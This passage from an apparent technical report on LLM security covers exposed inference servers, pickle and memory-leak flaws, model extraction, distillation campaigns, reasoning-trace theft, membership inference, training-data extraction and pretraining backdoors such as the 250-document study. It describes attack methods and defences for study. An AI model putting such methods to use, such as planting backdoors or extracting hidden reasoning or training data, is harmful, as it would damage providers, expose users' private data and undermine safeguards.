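SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model write a structured request for another program to carry out, such as "look up order 4417". SentinelLABS rates the combination of tools, public access and weak authentication as the most severe risk it found. The 48% figure comes from capability descriptions that the servers returned, so it doesn't show how many owners had connected a real tool.

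A language model can't look up an order by itself. If a separate application runs the owner's tools, a stranger who contacts Ollama directly gets back only the text of the model's request to use a tool. The danger is much greater when the exposed program also runs the tools.

Intruder found more than 90 exposed installations of n8n and Flowise, two platforms for building agents and automated workflows, in sectors including government and finance. One Flowise installation listed its stored credentials but hid their values. A visitor could still take data by using the tools connected to those credentials. Another installation offered functions for writing files and running code.

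### Flaws in the connections between processes

A login at the inference endpoint doesn't protect the server's other connections. Large models often run as several processes that exchange messages, sometimes across several machines. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports a flaw in these connections in inference servers from companies including Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft.

The servers used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to pass Python objects between processes. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds the object with pickle, which can run code while loading. The servers didn't check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach one of these connections over the network could send an object that ran code on the server, without going through the gateway or the model.

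The developers had assumed, much as Ollama's had, that only trusted programs could connect. That assumption is reasonable when two processes on one machine share a private connection. But ZeroMQ can also listen on every network address, and Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets (connection points) on the public internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in active use, but the total isn't a count of vulnerable servers, because many other programs use ZeroMQ.

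Oligo first noticed the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then found nearly identical code in other projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and vLLM is another server with the same flaw. Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both, and the copied code in each project relied on the same assumption about who could connect.

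The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, and Modular replaced it with msgpack, so a message could no longer specify a function for the receiver to call. vLLM changed its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA added a keyed hash to messages to prove that the sender knows a shared secret. This keeps strangers out, but if the messages still use pickle, an attacker who takes over one process can use its secret to attack the others.

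When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server, Sarathi-Serve, was still vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for the original Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The gap is perhaps understandable, because the danger depends heavily on whether an outsider can reach the socket.

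### A model file that leaked other users' questions

In 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in how Ollama handled uploaded models (CVE-2026-7482). Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains how the flaw worked.

A GGUF file declares the size of each tensor. When Ollama quantised an uploaded model, it read as many numbers as the file declared without checking that the file contained that many. If the file declared a million numbers but held only a few thousand, Ollama kept reading whatever came next in memory. It then saved it all in the new model file as if it were weights.

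The memory could contain other users' questions, system prompts, and environment variables, where companies often keep API keys. A stranger could collect the data by having Ollama upload the new model to a server of their choice. Creating and uploading models are ordinary functions, and neither required a login.

Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a copy of Cyera's technical report, traces the flaw to the one place where Ollama used a Go package that removes this protection. Version 0.17.1 fixes it by checking that the declared tensors fit inside the file. The GGUF format didn't need to change, because the fault was in Ollama's code for reading it.

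Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. The public vulnerability catalogue had no entry for it until May, partly because Cyera's first request for an entry number went unresolved for almost two months. Until the entry appeared, attackers could study the published code change, but administrators had no official warning that the update was urgent. In the entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation as of 4 May.

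Cyera says the flaw put about 300,000 public servers at risk but doesn't explain how it counted them. It also says Ollama listens on all network addresses by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation and the catalogue entry. The flaw is serious regardless of that count. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* rates it "Important" and confirms that the two functions lack authentication.

### Closing the server to strangers

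If only one person uses the server, it can stay on 127.0.0.1. The support company needs to let customers in, so it could keep Ollama on the local address and put a gateway in front of it, but the gateway must check credentials. Ollama's documentation includes a sample configuration for Nginx, a common gateway program, that forwards requests from a public port and doesn't require a password. Copying it unchanged would let anyone on the internet use the server, even though Ollama itself listens only on the local address.

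Cisco also recommends changing the default port and hiding the server's name. This would avoid a search like Cisco's own, but it isn't much protection, because Censys scans all 65,535 ports and found over a quarter of Ollama servers on non-default ports.

A good gateway also logs each customer's requests and limits how fast they can be sent. LeakIX notes that Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so without a gateway the company might be unable to tell what a stranger had done. A firewall should block every other route to the server. It should also restrict connections between internal processes, because a gateway doesn't protect against flaws like ShadowMQ.

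Customers need to query models but not to create or delete them, so the gateway can forward only queries and reserve the management functions for administrators. With this separation, a customer couldn't have exploited CVE-2026-7482 even on an old version of Ollama, because the attack depended on creating and uploading a model. A single password for everything would be weaker, because anyone who had it could use every function.

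Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs, which limits the damage when something gets past the gateway. The inference server doesn't need administrator rights on its machine, and most API keys can be stored elsewhere. MITRE's entry recommends restricting outgoing connections, which would stop Ollama from uploading a model to a stranger's server. The company can also make the order-lookup tool use the logged-in customer's permissions, so that the database will reject the request if a customer gets the model to request someone else's order.

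The company still has to install updates. About 1,000 of the servers LeakIX found were running versions with a flaw from 2024 that could give a stranger full control. Private servers need updates too. Cyera points out that many firms use Ollama as a shared assistant for staff, and CVE-2026-7482 could have let any employee read colleagues' conversations.

### Should a local tool have its own login?

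Ollama's users have been asking for built-in authentication since October 2023, according to LeakIX, and some have submitted working code. The maintainers turned it down and recommended a proxy (another name for this kind of gateway). The project's founder explained that different users need different login systems, so "we try to keep Ollama focused on serving an http API". Cornelißen wrote in November 2026 that the local interface still didn't require a login.

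There are reasonable arguments for leaving a built-in login out of Ollama. A new installation doesn't accept outside connections, and a password would be a nuisance on a computer with one user. A dedicated gateway can also give customers and administrators different permissions, which a simple password can't. Companies that already have a gateway may not want to maintain a second login system.

LeakIX replies that "nobody does it" and treats its 12,269 open servers as proof. The count can't prove that, because the scan looked for servers without authentication and so left out any behind a properly configured gateway. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a Mysterium VPN finding that only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a web login in front of them. That finding has the same problem, because the sample excluded endpoints that the public can't reach.

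The scans do show that thousands of people followed the instructions for opening Ollama to a network without adding a login. LeakIX's better argument is that this has happened before. MongoDB, a database program, used to accept outside connections without a password, and in January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases and demanded ransoms. MongoDB's developers later changed the defaults. Elasticsearch, a search engine for companies' own data, had much the same problem before its developers turned on security by default.

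Since 2016, the database Redis has had a protected mode that refuses outside connections unless the owner explicitly configures them. A similar compromise would suit Ollama, which could refuse to listen on a public address until the owner either sets a key or confirms that a gateway handles logins. People who use it on one computer wouldn't notice the change. Servers whose owners never update would remain unprotected. So would servers behind a gateway that forwards everything to the local address, so the Nginx example in the documentation would need a password too.

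## What permitted queries reveal about a model and its data

A gateway with a proper login keeps strangers off the support company's inference server, but the customers who log in are still outsiders. The answers they receive depend on the model's weights, and the weights depend on the training data, so a customer who collects enough answers can learn about both without bypassing the login.

Such a customer could be after several things:

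- the model's parameters, meaning some or all of the weights (model extraction)
- a second model that behaves like the first, trained on the first one's answers (distillation)
- whether a particular record, such as one person's support ticket, was in the training data (membership inference)
- the training text itself (training-data recovery)

Success at one of these attacks doesn't imply success at another. A distilled copy can have completely different weights from the original, and an attacker can learn that a ticket was in the training data without recovering any of its text. None of these attacks requires stealing the weights file.

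### Solving for a linear model

Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that simple models can give themselves away completely. Suppose a company offers a model that takes two numbers about a customer, x = (x₁, x₂), and returns the probability p that the customer will cancel. Inside, the model computes the log-odds, which are another way to write a probability:

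ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The company has set w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The attacker knows the formula but not these numbers, and sends three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

An attacker can recover an entire binary logistic regression model from the confidence scores it returns. A model with n inputs has n + 1 unknown numbers, so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. Tramèr and colleagues called this an equation-solving attack and designed another method for decision trees. They tested their attacks on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon.

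Rounding the returned probabilities barely helps, even though returning less detail is the obvious defence. If the service rounds them to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker gets b ≈ 0.49 and w ≈ (1.95, −0.98), which is close enough for most purposes.

Returning only "yes" or "no" protects the model more. The three answers would be yes, yes and no, which fit countless models. Even unlimited queries wouldn't reveal the exact weights, because w = (4, −2) and b = 1 would give the same answers as the real model. The attacker can still send more queries, find roughly where the answers change, and train an approximate copy. Tramèr and colleagues found these attacks less effective but still potentially harmful.

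### The last layer of a language model

A large language model has far too many weights to solve for in this way, but its last layer is linear. Before choosing the next token, the model has reduced the conversation to a list of h numbers called the hidden state, s. The last layer multiplies s by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Ws

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state, so the token scores can't vary independently. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens with scores a, b and a + b. The model can produce the scores (1, 2, 3) or (4, −1, 3), but never (1, 2, 7). Every possible output lies on a plane in three-dimensional space. In a real model, each output is a list of tens of thousands of scores, but all possible outputs lie in a space with at most h dimensions, where h is the size of the hidden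 state.

Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of commercial models:

1. They collected the scores for more prompts than the hidden state has numbers, and put them in a large table.
2. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to measure how much a table varies in each independent direction. After h directions, the variation dropped almost to zero, which revealed h.
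3. The same calculation gave them W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix G, the matrix WG with the hidden state G⁻¹s gives the same scores as W with s, so no set of outputs can tell the two apart.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which would have prevented the first step on its own. But the API also let users make a token more or less likely by adding a "logit bias" to its score. The researchers could raise any token into the returned list, read its probability, and correct for the bias they had added.

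"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Their hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. The attack also found the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden state, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack doesn't reach the layers underneath, so it recovers too little of a model to make a working copy.

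OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. OpenAI stopped users from combining logit bias with the returned probabilities in the way the attack needed. Removing logit bias altogether would have been simpler, but other researchers use it to make models answer in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of tokens the model must not use, which would preserve some of its uses.

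Another possible defense is to change the model. A nonlinear step in the last layer would break the pattern, but the extra layer would be very large. A less demanding option is to add false dimensions to the last layer that are too weak to affect the answers much but strong enough to make the model look wider than it is.

### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation needs only ordinary text, so hiding a model's output probabilities doesn't stop it. A developer sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains another model (the student) to imitate them. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it through their API without permission.

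In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it said the companies used proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

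By September, the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies and gave totals for five. These totals cover different periods, so the table includes a daily average calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
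| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange with a model becomes a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers had no way of knowing that their questions, some of which contained live passwords, were going to another company.

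### How far to trust the attribution

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence". The evidence it listed in February included matching network addresses, payment methods shared between accounts, and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

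This kind of evidence could identify a customer behind a proxy, but outsiders can't inspect it. Proxies also make it harder to tell which company sent which requests. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The finding that somebody was collecting answers on a huge scale is therefore more certain than the total for any one company.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. This gives it a reason to publicise the campaigns, but doesn't make the accusations false. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report.

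EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the US government has also accused Chinese companies of distillation, naming six in an advisory of 8 September. Anthropic shares information with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on Anthropic's evidence.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign against the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the centre of it, but wasn't sure whether all the operators were a single actor. In July, Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

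None of these figures measures how much the students gained. That would require training the same student with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies usually hide the full text and show a summary, because the reasoning can contain steps missing from the answer that a student model can learn from.

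The full reasoning still leaves the company's servers, as an encrypted block that the API sends to the customer. The customer's software returns the block with the next message so that the model can continue its work. In the campaign OpenAI described, the operators put a block into a different conversation and asked the model there to reveal the block's contents. OpenAI's system decrypted the block for the model, as it was supposed to, so the operators didn't have to break the encryption.

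Tom's Hardware also describes a paper dated 10 August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by independent researchers who tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had a weaker model write out the encrypted reasoning of a frontier model from the same company in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the attack. Their work confirms that the method was practical but does not show who else used it.

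The fix is to check whether the block belongs where the customer has put it. *Preserved thinking* explains that on Anthropic's newest models, the API rejects a block if the customer has changed the earlier messages, the tools or the system prompt. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

OpenAI tested its new defences with automated attackers and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

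These are large improvements, but an attacker can try many times and reuse whatever works. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new defensive methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, but calls the evidence early. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure wouldn't include data taken by methods it hasn't noticed.

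Hiding the reasoning may also protect less than these efforts suggest. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries that users normally see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and with less, the copy trained on summaries did better.

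### Was a record in the training data?

Membership in the training data can be sensitive by itself. If a debt-advice charity trains a model on its clients' letters, anyone who can show that a person's letter was included learns that the person asked for help with debt.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Shokri and colleagues with the first membership inference attack. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target model, some with a particular record and some without it, and checked which group the target's answers resembled more.

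A simpler attack uses the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability. *Win-k* (2025) defines the general method as computing a score for the text and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if a model gives every token in one ticket a probability of 0.5 and every token in another 0.2, the losses are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would conclude that the first ticket was in the training data and the second wasn't.

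The weakness is that a ticket made of stock phrases can be predictable even if the model has never seen it. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains that training text and other text overlap so much that the signal is hard to isolate. Larger models are harder to attack this way because developers train them on more data with fewer passes over each text, so each text leaves less of a trace.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC scores of about 0.55 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance) for established attacks on fine-tuned models. These scores are low even though fine-tuned models should be easier targets, since companies often train them several times on a small dataset. In one test, the loss attack found only 2.2% of the training texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other texts. If one candidate text in a hundred were in the training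 data, about 98% of the attacker's positive results at that threshold would be wrong.

Attackers with far more resources do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) updated the shadow-model approach by training many reference models of up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

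Many APIs no longer return the probabilities needed to compute a loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests a method that needs only text. The tester gives the model the start of a document, collects several continuations, and counts how many short phrases in them match the document's real continuation.

An attacker can also combine weak signals from many texts to test whether a whole dataset was in the training data. A publisher with thousands of articles could use the same method, but the result is hard to turn into proof, as Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024). To know how often the test gives a false alarm, the publisher would need comparable articles that the model definitely hadn't seen. Newer articles won't do, because they differ in other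 ways, such as the events they mention.

### Recovering the training text

A long passage that a model reproduces word for word is much stronger evidence that the passage was in its training data, because an exact match is very unlikely to occur by chance. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 promising samples, and confirmed that over 600 contained memorised training text, including some people's contact details. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes began to output training text when they asked it to repeat one word forever. They recovered over 10,000 examples for about $200.

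Memorisation is very uneven. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that even the largest models they tested hadn't memorised most books.

Commercial safeguards don't always prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. After bypassing the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they extracted 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

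Famous books appear in training data many times, in copies and quotations, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. A support ticket usually appears once, but if the company trains for several passes over its tickets, or many tickets include the same customer's address, the model trains on that text repeatedly too. The near-chance membership results don't rule out memorisation of tickets, because they are averages, and a model can memorise a few records completely while retaining little trace of the rest.

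### What eavesdroppers and other customers can learn

An inference endpoint can also expose its users' questions to other people. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece, but an eavesdropper on the same network can still see the size of each packet and when it arrives.

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues used the sizes of encrypted packets to work out the length of each token, then trained a language model to guess the words. They reconstructed 29% of responses accurately and identified the topic of 55%.

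McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft had a more modest aim in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They tried to detect from packet sizes and timing whether a user was asking about one chosen topic, such as money laundering. Their classifiers were nearly perfect for many of the 28 models they tested. A government that monitors a network could use such a classifier to pick out people for closer attention without reading their conversations.

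The service can send several tokens together or add random padding to each packet. Batching makes the answer appear less smoothly, and padding uses more bandwidth. Neither removed the leak completely in Microsoft's tests.

Caches create a different leak. Many prompts start with the same text, so a server can save its work on that opening and reuse it to respond faster to the next prompt that shares it. If customers share a cache, one can send a guess at another's prompt and see whether the answer starts unusually quickly. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2025) found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI.

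Keeping each customer's messages in a separate cache stops this, but means repeating some work. The support company can still share a cache for its system prompt, which is the same for everyone.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

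Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the model would have turned out much the same without the record. The usual training method limits how much each example can affect the weights at every step, then adds random noise.

The definition also limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training data, and δ is negligible, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% of the records inside. This limit is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 7.4% for ε = 2. For ε = 8, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit at that error rate.

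The noise added for differential privacy makes a model worse. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the support company protects each ticket at ε = 2, a customer with five tickets has a combined ε of 10, which is almost no guarantee. The company would have to protect each customer's tickets as a group, which requires more noise. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent distillation, because a student model can copy what the original does well without access to individual records.

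### What the defences cost legitimate users

Withholding probabilities would matter very little to the support company, since its customers only want to read the answers. It would matter more to developers who use a general-purpose API, some of whom need probabilities to measure a model's confidence or control its output.

A rate limit slows extraction from one account, but the large campaigns used thousands of accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. An honest developer running a coding agent could plausibly send as many. No usable limit would have stopped Moonshot's relay, which averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, or OpenAI's campaign, which averaged about four requests per user in total.

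Providers therefore try to link accounts that belong to the same operation. Anthropic looks for shared infrastructure and irregular activity, and can ask users it suspects to prove their identity. This addresses the problem, but it requires collecting more information about everyone and may cast suspicion on honest people who share a network or payment service with a proxy's customers.

Classifiers that block extraction attempts can also block legitimate requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 blocked requests for every million legitimate ones. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic bills persistent abusers for blocked queries, so a customer wrongly classified as an abuser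 could pay for requests that Anthropic refused.

The checks on encrypted reasoning affect more people. Developers often shorten old messages to save space, or change a model's tools halfway through a task, and either can now cause an error. They can drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that the model may then produce many more tokens, which customers pay for. Anthropic first applied the checks only to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and then to all accounts on its latest Fable and Mythos models.

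O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for those tokens and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary could omit the step that would have warned them. His objection is strongest for agents that can delete files or spend money. The support company's customers need the reasoning less, but its engineers might want to read it when the model looks up the wrong person's order. Because the company runs an open-weight model on its own server, it can keep the full reasoning for its engineers and send customers only the answer.

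## Outside data in automated retraining

In the support company's weekly retraining loop, customers supply the material for the next model, using only the chat window and the rating buttons.

### One week in the loop

The loop repeats six steps:

1. It collects the week's rated conversations from the company's database.
2. A filter discards spam, personal details and anything that looks malicious.
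3. The loop labels the remaining answers. It counts an answer with a thumbs-up as good and one with a thumbs-down as bad.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers like the good ones more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely.
5. An automatic test gives the new model a score.
6. If the score is high enough, the loop puts the new model on the inference server.

Until step 4, a malicious conversation affects only the customer who wrote it. Training then lets it influence the shared weights, and the release delivers those weights to every customer.

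Automation has also removed three human checks. If the company retrained the model by hand, an employee would read a sample of the data, someone would judge whether each answer was good, and a manager would decide whether to release the result. The loop replaces these checks with a filter, the customers' ratings and a minimum score. The ratings are the riskiest replacement because they come from outsiders, whereas the company controls the filter and the minimum score.

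Some retraining loops also select which items to learn from. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes malware detectors that their owner retrains on the files that differ most from their earlier training data. Selecting these files is sensible because a detector is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar ones, but it also lets an attacker get a file selected by making it unusual. The attacker can't attach a false label in this design, so the file has to harm the detector while correctly labeled, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

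### Tay, expired websites and Wikipedia

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is commonly cited as a warning about systems that learn from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay is an imperfect example of data poisoning, because some of the worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words, which requires no training. It did show how quickly hostile users will turn up when a system learns in public and nobody approves its messages before they are posted.

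An attacker can also poison data without interacting with the model. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their maintainers from distributing the images. Developers download the images later, sometimes after several years. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses.

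Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, use the term split-view poisoning for attacks in which a dataset's maintainer and the developer see different content. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied.

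Their other attack, frontrunning, targets datasets that copy a changing website at set times. Wikipedia's official snapshot went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when it would reach an article and edit it just beforehand. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the false version.

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of every image, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets did so. However, checking hashes also excludes images that a website has only resized. For snapshots, the researchers suggested visiting the pages in a random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have time to check them.

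### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) describes what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on the standard amount of text for that size, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

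The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the result using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

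With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

This finding was surprising because earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide them without adding work. The number matters for backdoors in particular. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured the general loss of quality and found that it rises with the poisoned share of the data.

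The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model, and producing gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German almost disappeared after they fine-tuned the model to answer in English.

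A more harmful backdoor has since survived such training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that operate a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, at a rate of 0.1%, and kept the three later rounds of training clean. The trigger was a kind of text that could easily occur in a user's request. For 92.7% of the test prompts that contained it, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare, artificial trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

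A rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. A similarly small amount of poison may therefore be enough for a harmful backdoor too, though a less reliable one.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack was more successful on larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite when they poisoned models to prefer one company over its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Their attack had no trigger, and clean fine-tuning may correct a general preference more easily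 than a response to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose the support company collects 100,000 new conversations a week, 1% of them are malicious, and its filter stops 95% of those:

- 100,000 × 1% = 1,000 malicious conversations
- 1,000 × 5% = 50 that get past the filter each week
- 50 × 5 weeks = 250

The total reaches 250 only if the company keeps the old conversations and trains on them again. If it started from the same checkpoint every week and used only that week's data, the number would stay at 50. The conversations also have to support the same attack, because conversations from people with different aims don't combine into one backdoor.

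More clean data wouldn't help much. Collecting twice as many honest conversations would halve the poisoned share, but the 250 malicious conversations would still be there. To keep the total below 250 over a year, the filter would have to stop more than 99.5% of malicious conversations.

The 95% is only an average over the inputs the company used to test the filter. An attacker who finds a wording that gets through can use it again, and the filter may stop almost none of those attempts.

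Graf and colleagues measured a real filtering process. They wanted to know how often a comment that an attacker tries to post on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of pages. They found that:

- 3.4% of the pages had comments
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text
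- 5.5% of those then survived the filters for language and quality

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The filters removed most of the comments, but they were designed to find badly written text, not malicious text. The researchers' attack comments survived at about the same rate as natural ones.

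Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the false claims, presumably because a good rewrite keeps the meaning.

### Why 250 doesn't carry over to fine-tuning

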